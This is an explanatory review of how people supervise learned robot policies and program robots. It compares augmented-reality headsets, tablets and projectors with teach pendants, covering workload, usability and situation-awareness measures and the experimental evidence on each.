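# Human supervision of learned robot policies: how interface design and warnings affect the operator

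## What does a person supervising a learned robot policy do?

A learned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that turns camera images and the robot's joint readings into motion commands. Engineers train it on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error instead of writing out its steps. Learned policies still fail in ways that nobody foresaw, so laboratories commonly keep a person nearby who watches the robot and can intervene. The robotics literature calls this person the operator, a word it also uses for someone who programs an ordinary industrial robot. An intervention is any act by which the operator stops, redirects or takes over a robot that is acting on its own.

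The operator works through an interface such as a hand-held control unit, a screen, a headset, or sometimes only a button. Most experiments on these interfaces involve people who program robots step by step or share a workspace with them. Far fewer involve people supervising a learned policy. How well findings about programming apply to supervision depends on how much the two jobs differ, and the clearest difference is what the operator can inspect beforehand.

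### Programmed robots and learned policies

To make a programmed robot arm put a carrot in a pot, a trained operator usually uses what the US workplace-safety agency OSHA (1987) described as teach-and-repeat. The operator drives the arm with a portable control unit, called a teach pendant, and stores the task as a series of small moves. The arm moves slowly during this teaching, according to OSHA's technical manual. *Digital Twin for Human–Robot Interactions by Means of Industry 4.0 Enabling Technologies* (Gallala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes two other methods. In lead-through programming, the operator pushes the arm along the path by hand and the robot records it. In offline programming, the operator first builds and tests the motion in a simulation. The paper's own system shows a virtual arm carrying out the planned job in the real room, and the operator approves or rejects the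 plan before the real arm moves.

All these methods produce a finite list of steps and positions that the operator can read and rehearse. If the carrot lies five centimetres too far left and the program uses no camera, the gripper misses it and closes where anyone who had read the program would expect.

A learned policy has no such list. When the carrot moves, the camera image changes, so the motion changes too, usually for the better. But nobody can read in advance what the arm will do, and a rehearsal shows only what it did that time. In a Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) lists factors that can disrupt current policies: an object's shape, position or appearance, the lighting, and the phrasing of the instruction. He argues that designers may be unable to anticipate some of the resulting failures. Many policies also draw their motions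 at random from a learned distribution, so the same scene can produce different movements.

A successful rehearsal is therefore evidence of how likely the policy is to succeed. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured success rates on a version of the carrot task in which the arm places a pot on a stove, transfers the carrot and closes the lid. A policy trained on ten demonstrations completed the whole task in one of 25 runs, although it got through more than a third of the stages on average. A larger pretrained model, given the same number of demonstrations, completed the task in ten of 25 runs. An operator who watched only one of those ten runs would have had the wrong idea of the fifteen that failed.

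The larger model is a vision-language-action model. Developers build such a model by taking a network trained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot motions, so that an operator can type an instruction such as "put the carrot in the pot". *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that most recent ones have three to seven billion parameters. Many can run only a few times a second (about six for OpenVLA, a widely used open model), but an arm needs tens of commands a second to move smoothly. Developers partly solve this problem with action chunks, which are short sequences of future motions that the policy predicts all at once. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced chunks into robot learning for another reason, which was to reduce compounding errors. A small error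 moves the arm into a position that the demonstrations never covered, which makes the next prediction worse. If the policy predicts *k* steps at a time, it makes *k* times fewer predictions over the task, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

In the set-up of Jiang and colleagues, the arm takes 20 steps a second and a chunk holds 30 steps, so each chunk covers a second and a half. The interface can therefore show a preview of motion that the policy has predicted but the arm has not yet carried out. The arm may not follow the whole preview, because the policy computes a new chunk every ten steps, or half a second, and this replaces the rest of the old one. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) points out that the scene may also have changed before the arm acts on a chunk, since the whole chunk comes from a single observation. If somebody nudges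 the carrot, the arm keeps moving for a moment towards where the carrot was.

Some learned policies partly resemble programmed robots. Kadam and Parsa describe vision-language-action models in which a high-level model writes a subtask in words or draws a path, and a low-level policy carries it out. An operator can read "pick up the carrot" and judge whether that is the right subtask, but the words don't indicate how the gripper will approach the carrot.

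### The operator's work, from first check to correction

*The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a textbook chapter on automatic control, describes the operator of a capable machine as mainly a monitor, who must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether it needs human skill. With a learned policy, the operator begins that estimate before the run by trying the policy on cases where it ought to work, because there is no program to read. Agia assumes a validation stage of this kind and uses the successful runs as a record of normal behaviour. Given the sensitivities he lists, a careful operator would also check whether the light resembles the light in the demonstrations, whether the carrot lies in a region they covered, and whether anything blocks a camera.

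Once the arm starts, the operator watches it. With a programmed robot, the operator can compare the motion with a known sequence, but with a learned policy they have to keep predicting what comes next. Jiang and colleagues argue that a preview reduces this effort. The claim is plausible but not shown, because their main experiments measured the policy's success and its recovery motions, not the operator's effort.

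It is hard for a supervisor to tell whether something is wrong. Agia separates erratic failures, in which successive predictions conflict and the arm may hit its surroundings, from failures of progress, in which the motion is consistent but the arm stalls or drifts away from the task. A supervisor has to react at once if the gripper jerks between the carrot and the rim of the pot, but has time to think if it hovers over the stove. The motion can also be smooth but wrong. In the carrot task of Jiang and colleagues, the predicted motion sometimes headed for the pot before the gripper had grasped the carrot, which looks fine to anyone who has lost track of the order of the steps. Some mistakes don't lead to failure, since a policy that misses a grasp may try again and succeed. Software called a runtime monitor can estimate whether the policy is failing, but it also raises false alarms and misses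 some failures.

The simplest way for the operator to intervene is to stop the robot, but this leaves the carrot in mid-air and the task unfinished. Taking over lets the work continue. In an older training method called DAgger, the human expert had to supply the correct actions without being fully in control of the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, objected that this can reduce safety, and that the lag a person feels between command and motion is likely to spoil the corrections. In their variant, the human decides when to take over. The physical method of taking over varies between systems. Jiang and colleagues have the operator hold a trigger on a hand controller and steer the gripper by moving the hand. In *PAKT* (2026), the operator holds a button to pause the policy and guides the arm directly. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*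 (2025) describes a system in which the operator adds small corrections while the policy keeps running.

When the operator takes over, the robot's hand may jump to match the operator's if the two are in different poses. *ROVE* (2026) cites earlier work on dexterous hands that had this problem, and in which behaviour after the takeover also got worse. The system of Jiang and colleagues avoids the jump by starting from the arm's current pose and following only the operator's relative movements.

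The operator must also judge whether the policy can continue the task successfully before handing back control. In the carrot task, the operator steers the gripper to the carrot and closes it. Meanwhile, the policy keeps predicting motions and the headset keeps drawing them, but the arm does not execute them. Once the drawn path leads to the pot, the operator releases the trigger to hand back control. The system in *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also returns control to the policy in the middle of a task. It deletes any queued chunks at each change of control so that the arm does not execute motions computed for an earlier situation.

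Many of these systems train on what the operator did, so the operator's work continues after the robot finishes the task. In the system of Gu and colleagues, the operator confirms at the end of each run whether the task succeeded. Only confirmed successes enter the training data, where each step is labeled as human or policy. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that without such labels, a model may attribute the human's work to the policy if the record keeps only the smooth stretch after a takeover. Ordinary handling of the controls also becomes data. Jiang and colleagues count every motion displayed while the operator holds the trigger as rejected, except the last one shown before release. An operator who holds on a little longer out of caution may therefore teach the policy that a good motion was bad.

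*UniIntervene++* (2026) reports that most current methods rely on one person to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and make the correction. It proposes a software agent that decides when to intervene, chooses the correction and returns control to the policy, with the human as a safety backstop. The person then steers much less but must still notice when both the policy and the agent are wrong.

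### Pendants, screens, headsets and projectors

The teach pendant is the oldest of these interfaces and the only one designed around stopping the robot. It typically has a small screen, keys for moving the arm, and an emergency stop. The robot maker ABB defines an emergency stop as a control that overrides all others, cuts drive power and halts all moving parts. The pendant also has an enabling switch, which the operator must hold down while the arm moves. Pressing the switch must never start a movement by itself, according to DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from Germany's accident insurers.

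Modern enabling switches have three positions. The arm can move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position, and it stops if the operator lets go or squeezes harder, as the American standard reproduced in *Operation of enabling switches* requires. Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* explains that the third position is needed because a frightened person may drop what they are holding or clutch it tighter, and a two-position switch protects only the person who lets go.

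Compare the trigger in the carrot set-up. Letting go of a pendant's enabling switch stops the arm. Letting go of the trigger gives the arm straight back to the policy, which may be about to repeat the motion that made the operator step in. Two devices that feel much alike in the hand thus do opposite things when a startled person drops them, and someone trained on pendants would have a habit to unlearn. (A separate emergency stop helps, provided that the operator reaches for it.)

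The other interfaces mainly display information. A flat screen can show camera images, warnings and a predicted path drawn over the picture, but Jiang and colleagues point out that depth and orientation are hard to judge from a flat image. A tablet held up in front of the robot adds graphics to the live scene, called an augmented-reality (AR) overlay, but it occupies the operator's hands. A headset places the graphics in the space around the arm. In the carrot task, the operator sees two coloured trails, one for each tip of the gripper, which darken towards the later part of the chunk. The gap between the trails shows whether the gripper will be open or closed.

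Projectors can display information on the table or the floor. In *Augmented Reality and Robotics*, a survey of 460 papers, Suzuki, Karim and colleagues (2022) note that people standing together can share a projected display more easily than a headset view, but that an installed projector keeps the display in one place. A projector mounted on the robot moves with it. The researchers also expect overlays to save the operator from switching attention between the robot and a separate screen. The operator may still overlook other things while attending to the overlay.

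### How studies measure the operator

Experimenters usually count errors and time the task. Both measures are straightforward for programming, where an error might be a wrongly placed position and a shorter time is better. They need more care for supervision, where the errors that matter are missed failures and unnecessary interventions, and a run can finish quickly because the operator didn't notice a problem.

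Workload is the effort a task demands of the operator. Most studies measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After the task, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also compare the six items in pairs to set weights, but many studies skip this step and take the plain average. A low score can mean that the interface helped or that the operator had stopped paying attention.

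The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised, asks for agreement from 1 to 5 with ten statements, alternately favourable and unfavourable, such as whether the system was easy to use or needlessly complex. With *x*ᵢ as the answer to statement *i*, the score is

2.5 × [ Σ (*x*ᵢ − 1) over the odd-numbered statements + Σ (5 − *x*ᵢ) over the even-numbered ones ],

which runs from 0 to 100. A participant who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one produces a 75. The number is not a percentage of anything.

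Mica Endsley's widely used definition divides situation awareness into three levels, which are perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. For example, an operator watching an arm move a carrot to a pot sees that the gripper is closed, understands that it has closed beside the carrot and not on it, and predicts that the arm will carry nothing to the pot. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests this awareness directly. The experimenter freezes the task at unpredictable moments, blanks the displays, asks questions at all three levels, and compares the answers with the true state. This is easy in a simulator. With a real arm, the experimenter also has to hide the table, or the participant can see the answers. The third level is especially hard to test with a learned policy, because what happens next may not be determined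 when the task is frozen.

An interface can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. In one comparison listed in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), participants controlled a robot faster and with less workload using an ordinary controller than using an AR interface, but they found the AR interface more immersive.

A usability score does not measure safety, because none of the ten statements is about whether the operator noticed a failure or stopped the arm in time. An operator can give a high score to an overlay that draws a clear, confident-looking path, even though they watched the path and never saw that the gripper was empty. An interface that repeatedly requires confirmation can annoy people even while it helps them catch mistakes. When dangerous failures are rare, participants may also rate an interface without ever having needed it to help them stop one.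 If a dangerous motion occurs in one run out of 200, and 20 participants each supervise five runs, the chance that it never occurs in those 100 runs is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%.

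## Do people program robots better in augmented reality than on a teach pendant?

People program robots better in augmented reality (AR) on some tasks, but the advantage is uneven. A comparison from March 2026 had one group of operators program a set of assembly tasks with a standard teach pendant and another group with an AR interface. The AR group succeeded more often with a 16 mm rectangular peg and a waterproof connector, and finished faster with a 12 mm round peg, but reported no lower workload on the NASA-TLX. The researchers suggested that AR may help where a task needs a lot of mental interpretation, and that it adds little for parts with an unintuitive shape. That may be right, but if AR helped in general, it would probably have improved the same measure on most of the parts.

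Many other experiments compare AR with a desktop screen, a paper plan or guiding the arm by hand. Their results are often more favourable to AR, but they are weaker evidence about pendants than they seem, because of what an operator does with a pendant and which part of that work the graphics replace.

### Storing a position on a pendant

Suppose the operator wants the gripper just above the pot. They hold the enabling switch and move the arm with keys on the pendant, which is called jogging. In joint jogging, each key turns one joint. Turning the shoulder swings everything beyond it along an arc, which changes both the gripper's position and its tilt. Most people therefore use joint jogging to get the gripper roughly into position, then switch to moving it in straight lines.

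Straight-line jogging moves the tool centre point, a chosen point on the tool such as the midpoint between the fingertips, so the controller has to know where this point is. In *Augmented Reality for Industrial Robot Programmers*, Stadler, Kain and colleagues (2016) describe the usual calibration, in which the operator brings the tool centre point to a fixed mark, such as the tip of a nail, from at least four orientations, and the controller calculates the point's position. Whoever changes the gripper has to repeat the calibration.

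The operator also has to choose a coordinate frame, which decides what the keys mean. The base frame is fixed to the robot's foot, and the tool frame turns with the gripper. If the tool frame is turned by an angle θ about the vertical, a command to move a distance *d* along the tool's *x* axis moves the gripper, in base coordinates, by

(*d* cos θ, *d* sin θ).

When the angle between the two frames is 0°, the gripper moves in the direction the operator intends. At 90° it moves sideways, and at 180° it moves in the opposite direction. An operator who forgets which frame is active can press the key for "towards me" and push the gripper into the rim of the pot.

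Once the gripper is in place, the operator stores its position as a waypoint. A simple transfer needs a waypoint above the carrot, one at the carrot, a command to close the gripper, one or more waypoints that keep the arm clear of obstacles, and a waypoint over the pot. The robot may not pass exactly through every waypoint, because programmers often round off corners. Stadler and colleagues explain that the arm then starts turning towards the next waypoint as soon as it enters a zone around the current one. The operator must allow for this shortcut when judging whether the arm will clear the pot.

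### Placing points in the workspace

AR systems differ in how much of this procedure they change. Leins, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Programming with Augmented Reality*, changed very little. They rebuilt the pendant's controls inside a headset, so the operator still jogs the arm and stores waypoints. They also added graphics around the real robot. An arrow at the active joint shows which way it will turn. Coordinate axes appear at the tool centre point, so the operator can see which key moves the gripper towards the pot. The stored waypoints appear in the air as labelled markers joined by lines.

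Other systems don't use jogging. *End-User Robot Programming Using Mixed Reality* (Gadre, Rosen and colleagues, 2019) describes one in which the operator places virtual grippers, open or closed, where the real gripper should go, and corrects them by dragging them with hand gestures. Software plans the arm's motion through these points, and the operator can view the planned path as a trail in the room before sending it to the robot. If an object in the task, such as a carrot, is later in a different place, the operator copies the program and drags one or two of the virtual grippers to new positions.

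In *Human-Robot Collaboration* by Carriero, Calzone and colleagues (2023), the operator drags a single virtual gripper to the goal. The software draws a straight path to it, and the operator bends the path around an obstacle by pulling points along it. The system also checks whether the arm can reach the goal.

A tablet can do similar work. In *Augmented reality spatial programming paradigm applied to end-user robot programming*, Kapinus, Beran and colleagues (2024) let the operator attach actions such as "pick" to points in the scene and connect them in order. The operator sees each action where the robot will perform it. In a conventional program, the researchers write, the user may have to work out which of twenty identical-looking move instructions they want.

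### Where the errors come from

With a teach pendant, the operator has to work out how keys, numbers and directions correspond to the real arm. The typical mistake is choosing the wrong frame or axis, which is easier to do when looking back and forth between the robot and the display. Graphics shown at the gripper should help with both the matching and the looking back and forth.

People still make mistakes when they program robots in augmented reality. All twelve people who tried Kapinus and colleagues' tablet system had trouble with the virtual handle for moving a point. They were often unsure which axis they had selected, or selected the wrong one. They also misjudged the step size, and wondered why a point wasn't moving when it had moved a few millimetres. Most of them thought the blue lines between actions showed the robot's path, although the experimenter had told them during training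 that the lines showed only the order. That mistake could matter a good deal, because someone who believes the robot will follow a straight line will look for obstacles in the wrong place.

Depth is hard to judge for different reasons on a flat screen and in a headset. On a flat screen, every point along a line of sight appears at the same spot, so the operator has to turn the virtual camera to find out whether a waypoint is above the pot or behind it. A headset helps by giving each eye its own picture, but unless it has an accurate model of the pot, it will draw a virtual gripper that is behind the pot as though it were in front. Walking round the table usually shows where the gripper is, if the operator thinks to do it. Depth is less of a problem when teaching a point with a pendant, because the operator is looking at the real gripper beside the real pot.

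AR adds a source of error that pendants do not have, called registration error, which is any mismatch between the graphics and the real robot. Carriero and colleagues align the two by using the headset to detect a printed code. Over 25 calibrations, the virtual robot was off by an average of 1.1, 4.3 and 2.9 mm along the three axes and rotated by about 0.4°, 0.4° and 0.8° around them. Combined, these are a shift of 5.3 mm and a rotation of about one degree.

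The effect of the rotation error grows with distance from the robot's base. At a distance *r*, a rotation of ε radians moves the graphics by up to *r*ε. One degree is 0.0175 radians, so half a metre from the base the rotation adds up to 9 mm, and the total error can reach about 14 mm. That is tolerable for a waypoint above a pot but far too large for inserting a 12 mm peg. An earlier method that Carriero and colleagues cite had errors of 9 mm and 3.1°, and its rotation alone could move a point at that distance by 27 mm. Tablets can be much worse, and Kapinus and colleagues cite drift of around 8 cm in difficult conditions.

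Whether registration error gets into the program depends on how the operator sets the point. When the operator lines up a virtual gripper with a real object, the program stores the error along with the position. If the operator moves the real arm to the object instead, the coordinates come from the joint sensors, and the error only makes the marker appear slightly out of place. This is why Kapinus and colleagues have people guide the real arm by hand to points that must be precise. Doing so brings back physical work, and three participants worried about dropping the tablet because they had to hold it in one hand while moving the robot with the other.

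### Comparisons with a real pendant

The experiment by Leins and colleagues is the most useful here because it keeps the controls nearly the same. They randomly assigned 71 people to use either the pendant of a UR5e, a common six-joint arm, or the headset version. The pendant group had instructions on a separate tablet. Participants learned to turn single joints and then to move the tool centre point. Finally, they programmed the arm to move a workpiece from one carrier to another, continuing until the program ran correctly.

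The AR group took 23.1 minutes on average and the pendant group took 26.7, but the researchers did not test this difference statistically. Usability on the 0-to-100 scale was 82.6 for AR and 79.3 for the pendant, and the statistical model's interval for the difference ran from 3.6 points in the pendant's favour to 8.9 points in AR's. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the effort caused by the interface at 1.7 with AR and 1.9 with the pendant. Neither the usability difference nor the effort difference was significant. AR participants rated the task itself as less demanding, 2.4 against 3.1, but this difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests.

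So a large average benefit is unlikely, at least for this task and design, but a small one is possible. The researchers point out that the pendant had already scored well, which left little room for improvement.

The effect of AR may also differ between people. Before comparing the groups, Leins and colleagues measured how well participants could rotate shapes in their heads, using a 20-point test. In the pendant group, each additional point was associated with a usability rating 1.5 points higher. In the AR group, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. The researchers take this as a sign that AR compensates for weaker spatial ability, which is plausible because the arrows and axes do some of the mental rotation for the operator. But there was still some association in the AR group, and the sample was too small to test whether the two groups really differed. The idea needs a larger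 experiment before anyone uses a rotation test to decide who gets a headset.

Kapinus, Materna and colleagues (2020), in *End-User Robot Programming Case Study*, found much bigger gains, but with only three people. They programmed a robot to pick up a bottle opener, hold it in front of a camera for inspection and put it into one of two boxes depending on the result. This took them 562, 749 and 510 seconds with the pendant, and 189, 309 and 146 seconds with an interface projected onto the table. All three also reported less workload and better usability with the projection.

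The three participants were about three times faster with the projected interface, but the experiment, which the researchers call preliminary, doesn't show that the projected graphics made the difference. Everyone used the pendant first, so they had already worked through the task once when they reached the projected interface. The projected interface also let them build the program from ready-made commands such as "pick from table". The researchers had prepared a few high-level functions for the pendant to make the comparison fairer, and they planned to prepare more for the next experiment.

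Studies that use standardised tasks may eventually give a better answer. In *Preliminary Study of Mixed Reality Interfaces for Collaborative Robot Programming*, Kamran, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) set out to compare success rates and cognitive load across a pendant, AR and virtual reality on a standard assembly board, but their pilot covered only the pendant.

### Comparisons with screens, paper and hand-guiding

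Gadre and colleagues asked 20 people to program a two-armed robot both with a headset and with a monitor, keyboard and mouse. The two interfaces offered the same functions, and half of the participants used the headset first. In the first task, the robot had to lift a cube over a wall and put it on a platform. In the second, participants adapted their program to a new starting position, a second cube and a higher wall.

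All 20 participants completed both tasks with the headset, and 18 did so with the monitor. Among those 18, the headset reduced the average time from 189 to 133 seconds for the first task and from 264 to 145 seconds for the second. Workload was 32 out of 100 with the headset and 46 with the monitor. These are sizeable effects, but the times don't reflect failed or slower attempts, because participants had up to five tries and the researchers recorded only the fastest successful one.

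The monitor is also a weak stand-in for a pendant. Participants had to steer a virtual camera around a 3D scan of the workspace to judge where things were, whereas a pendant user looks at the actual robot. A pendant user therefore already has much of the headset's greatest advantage over the monitor, which is that it shows positions in the real room. This may explain much of the difference between the large effects Gadre and colleagues found and the small ones Leins and colleagues found.

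The comparison by Stadler and colleagues is even further from industrial practice, although the 19 participants, all men, worked with industrial robots. Eight were robot programmers, and the rest were maintenance staff, software engineers or managers. The robot was a Sphero, a remote-controlled ball that they rolled around a one-metre board to imitate three programming tasks. In the AR condition, a tablet showed the required path over the picture of the board. In the other condition, the path was on a sheet of paper two metres away, and participants had to memorise it or walk over to look.

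Mental demand fell from 61 to 41 with the overlay, which isn't very surprising given how the other condition worked. A drawing on the table beside the ball might have reduced it by a similar amount. Tracing a path took longer with the overlay, 151 seconds against 110. The prototype sometimes lagged, and several participants said they felt more stressed because they could see when they were off the line. The researchers suspect that people slowed down to be more accurate, but they did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra 41 seconds improved it.

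Programming a robot in augmented reality takes less physical effort than hand-guiding it, but more mental effort. Carriero and colleagues had 45 people guide a robot arm holding a car part past an obstacle, first by pushing the arm and then with a HoloLens 2 headset. With the headset, physical demand fell from 24 to 14 and mental demand rose from 29 to 36. The headset scored 81 for usability, compared with 75 for hand-guiding. Everyone used the headset second, so they already knew the task by then.

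*Interactive Robot Programming for Surface Finishing via Task-Centric Mixed Reality Interfaces* (Willibald, Martensen and colleagues, 2025) also used hand-guiding as the comparison, in two experiments with 20 people each. Participants showed a robot which part of a surface to sand. In the first experiment, they either pushed the sanding tool over a box, with or without a headset that coloured the area the robot had identified, or marked points through the headset alone. The colouring made it much clearer to them what the robot had learned. It also tended to raise mental demand, which was significantly higher with three of the four headset versions than with no feedback. In interviews, participants mentioned the narrow field of view and the constantly changing graphics.

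In the second experiment, the robot had to sand part of a chair, and the researchers added a tablet and a projector that coloured the chair itself. People who marked the area on the tablet and saw it projected on the chair reported the lowest overall workload of all five versions, including lower workload than with the headset. They understood what the robot had learned better than with plain hand-guiding, and their mental demand was about as low.

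Programmers can also work faster on a familiar screen than in augmented reality, and prefer it overall. Krieglstein, Kolberg and colleagues, in *A Hybrid User Interface Combining AR, Desktop, and Mobile Interfaces*, gave six experienced programmers a simple placing task. They needed 6.2 minutes with the desktop program and 8.7 with a headset and a phone. When they could combine the devices freely on a harder task, they spent 70% of the time at the desktop and 27% in the headset. All six preferred the desktop if they could have only one device, but all six also found the headset best for setting rough positions. Four said the desktop was best for structuring the program, and two mentioned its advantage for entering exact values.

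The twelve participants in Kapinus and colleagues (2024) also did better with augmented reality. With the tablet, they completed the main task and found a given step in an existing program faster than with a desktop tool in which users assemble commands as blocks. Drawing a program in space works well for steps that have a clear location in the scene, but two participants were slow to find one that didn't, the movement of a conveyor belt. They took 124 and 310 seconds, while the others averaged about 26.

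### Novelty, practice and simpler commands

People often enjoy using a headset, and this affects their questionnaire answers. In the chair experiment by Willibald and colleagues, the headset versions scored higher than the tablet and projector only for novelty and stimulation. They did worse on efficiency, frustration and perceived errors, so choosing an interface by how exciting people found it would have led to the wrong choice.

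The order of use also affects ratings. In the experiment by Gadre and colleagues, people who had already used the headset rated the monitor 23 points lower for usability than people who used the monitor first. The researchers alternated the order so that the same interface didn't always benefit, but part of the average difference in ratings still comes from the contrast between the two. Time and success are less affected, although participants can learn the task on the first interface before they use the second.

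Practice with AR might make it less mentally demanding. In the study by Carriero and colleagues, the 31 participants with little AR experience reported a mental demand of 39 with the headset and 28 with hand-guiding, while the 14 experienced users reported 31 and 30. The researchers conclude that training could remove most of the extra load. That is plausible, but people who already own or use headsets may differ from others in more than practice. In the study by Stadler and colleagues, participants who had used AR before were the ones who became significantly slower with it, taking 159 seconds instead of 108. Perhaps they were exploring the tool, as the researchers suppose.

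Results for experts appear to conflict. In the Sphero experiment, experts reported less workload with AR, while the six novices showed no clear change. Stadler and colleagues suggest that the sparse graphics suited people who already knew what to do. The programmers in the study by Krieglstein and colleagues were also experts, but AR slowed them down. This is probably because hand gestures and a floating keyboard replaced a familiar kind of desktop software, whereas in the Sphero experiment an overlay replaced a paper plan. In the tablet experiment, too, the two people who preferred to program on the desktop were a junior robot programmer and someone who had programmed machine tools. Experienced pendant users would have a similar habit to set aside, which takes longer than an hour in a laboratory.

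The commands may matter more than any of this. AR systems are usually new research software, and their designers also simplify the task. A user who taps "pick" and points at the carrot doesn't have to set an approach waypoint, choose a frame or command the gripper. A pendant could offer the same shortcut, and some do. *Using Mobile AR for Rapid Feasibility Analysis for Deployment of Robots* (2025) shows how large the combined effect of AR and a simpler task can be. Experts planned a robot installation in 7.1 minutes on average with a phone-style AR tool. With RoboDK, a professional desktop program for simulating robots, only two finished within the 30-minute limit, and even they built the virtual workcell without planning the robot's path. The AR tool's speed is useful to anyone who wants a quick answer, but the study compared a simple tool with a comprehensive one.

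The advantage of augmented reality looks smaller when both interfaces use the same commands. Leins and colleagues added graphics to the pendant's own controls and found no significant average benefit. Gadre and colleagues also kept the functions the same and found a clear benefit, but they compared against a flat screen, not a pendant. Together, the experiments suggest that graphics in the workspace help most when the operator would otherwise have to reconstruct the scene from a picture, and that much of the reported advantage over pendants comes from simpler commands.

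### Which experiments counted errors

Speed and questionnaires dominate this literature. Few experiments recorded what went wrong, and those that did used different definitions.

| Comparison | AR compared with | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly tasks, March 2026 | Teach pendant | Success on each task |
| Leins and colleagues | Teach pendant | No count; participants continued until the program worked |
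| Kapinus and colleagues (2020) | Teach pendant | No count; notes on when participants needed help |
| Gadre and colleagues | Monitor and mouse | Success within five attempts |
| Kapinus and colleagues (2024) | Desktop blocks | Attempts needed to identify a program step |
| Krieglstein and colleagues | Desktop program | No count; everyone finished |
| Stadler and colleagues | Paper plan | None; time and workload only |
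| Carriero and colleagues | Hand-guiding | None; questionnaires only |
| Willibald and colleagues | Hand-guiding | Participants' own impression of their errors |

In the tablet experiment, participants found program steps faster in AR but no more accurately, needing 1.20 attempts on average compared with 1.17 on the desktop. Carriero and colleagues had participants fill in the questionnaires whether or not they had accomplished the task, so someone whose program failed could still have given a high usability score.

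*Optimizing Robot Programming* (2025) compared ordinary jogging with two other ways of controlling the robot. The researchers used software logs and an observer's notes to count collisions, objects gripped or released wrongly, and skipped steps. Separate counts are more informative than a single completion time because they would show, for example, whether coordinate axes at the gripper reduce collisions while a misaligned hologram causes more failed grasps. But counts made during the session can miss a program that runs correctly once, passing a few millimetres from the rim of the pot, and then hits the pot when someone puts it down slightly to the left.

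## What do overlays help an operator notice, and what do they leave unnoticed?

Someone has to watch the arm while a program runs, even if the program has been tested. Overlays can make this easier, but the evidence so far suggests that they mainly help the operator notice what they show. In the experiment that tested this most directly, people wearing AR glasses were better at locating a robot than people using a phone, but they were not reliably better at predicting what it would do and were no more aware of the rest of the room.

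### What an overlay can show while the robot runs

The robot's position is the simplest thing to draw, and it is useful when furniture hides the robot. An overlay can also show the robot's state, such as whether its battery is low or it is waiting for help, which people often can't tell by looking at it. The overlay can show where the robot will go next, what it has detected, or how far to each side its camera can see.

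Tanke (2013), in *Improving Situational Awareness during Human-Robot Interaction using a Head-Mounted Display*, tested overlays showing a robot arm's state and destination with ten people. Participants put stickers on oranges and laid them on a table, where the arm picked them up and packed them. When a box was full, the arm stopped until the participant pressed a key, which stood for replacing the box. The overlay showed a virtual copy of the arm that turned green and pulsed when the real arm stopped. Average reaction time was 2.49 seconds without the overlay and 1.62 seconds with it. In a second experiment, participants had to press the key whenever the arm set off for the left-hand box, and the virtual arm showed where the real one was going. Reaction time fell from 1.68 to 1.42 seconds with the overlay.

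The first result is larger, probably because the overlay showed participants information they otherwise had to guess. An arm that has stopped because the box is full looks just like one that has run out of oranges. A lamp might have worked as well, and Tanke acknowledges that a light or buzzer could replace the headset in simple cases. Participants also handled no more oranges per minute with the overlay. In both conditions they wore the headset, which cut their field of view from about 178° to 40°, so watching the arm without graphics was harder than normal.

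Participants in these experiments knew which event to wait for. A quick reaction to an expected signal is useful, but it is weak evidence of whether the same person would notice something nobody had told them to expect.

### Looking at the scene without noticing it

Overlays let the operator look less often at a separate screen, but their graphics sit in the line of sight and compete for attention with everything behind them. People can look straight at an object and fail to notice it because they are attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

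The early evidence comes from aviation. A head-up display puts flight data in the pilot's view of the outside world, so the pilot doesn't have to look down at the instruments. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) recounts a NASA experiment in which an aircraft unexpectedly taxied onto the runway. Pilots took longer to respond when they used the head-up display, and two of the eight didn't notice the aircraft at all. But the head-up and head-down instruments had different formats, so the display's position might not have been the cause. Christopher Wickens and Jeffrey Long later showed pilots identical symbols in both positions in a flight simulator, and the pilots were again slower to respond to an unexpected aircraft when the symbols were head-up.

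An operator watching a robot is in a similar position when the danger is rare and the overlay doesn't show it. If the overlay traces the gripper's path and somebody reaches for the pot, the overlay doesn't change.

### AR glasses against a phone

In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with a moving robot at Duke University. Thirty people did a simulated search-and-rescue task in a room full of tables, chairs and boxes. A four-legged robot went ahead, scanning tables and marking those where it needed a human. The participant walked to each marked table and worked on a word-search puzzle there for 30 to 60 seconds while the robot continued its search.

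The researchers randomly assigned 15 people to use AR glasses and 15 to use a phone. The glasses showed a red sphere above the robot, even when obstacles were in the way. They also showed red arrows on the floor along the next 4.5 metres of the robot's path, a dashed line to the next table, and a small map in the corner of the view. The phone showed the robot, its path and the route to the next table on a map.

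The researchers tested situation awareness with Endsley's freeze technique three times, always while the participant was walking between tables. Each time, they stopped the robot and turned the glasses white, and the participant answered three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings. Each set had one question for each level of awareness. The phone group also wore the glasses, so that the blanking and eye tracking worked the same way for everyone.

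At the first freeze, a toy car had just driven across the participant's route as the robot approached. Participants had to say where the robot was, whether it was getting closer, and whether it could hit them if they stood still. They answered similar questions about the car. The second freeze came just before a table that blocked the way at head height, while the robot was in the other half of the room. At the third, the robot was close by and a researcher was walking past, looking at a phone.

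In the first freeze, 13 of the 15 AR users knew where the robot was, compared with seven of the 15 phone users. That difference was significant, but the differences on the other two questions about perceiving the robot were not. AR didn't reliably help users understand the robot or predict its next move. Its advantage was significantly smaller for prediction than for perception, and AR users may even have predicted worse than phone users. The groups didn't differ significantly on any of the nine questions about the surroundings.

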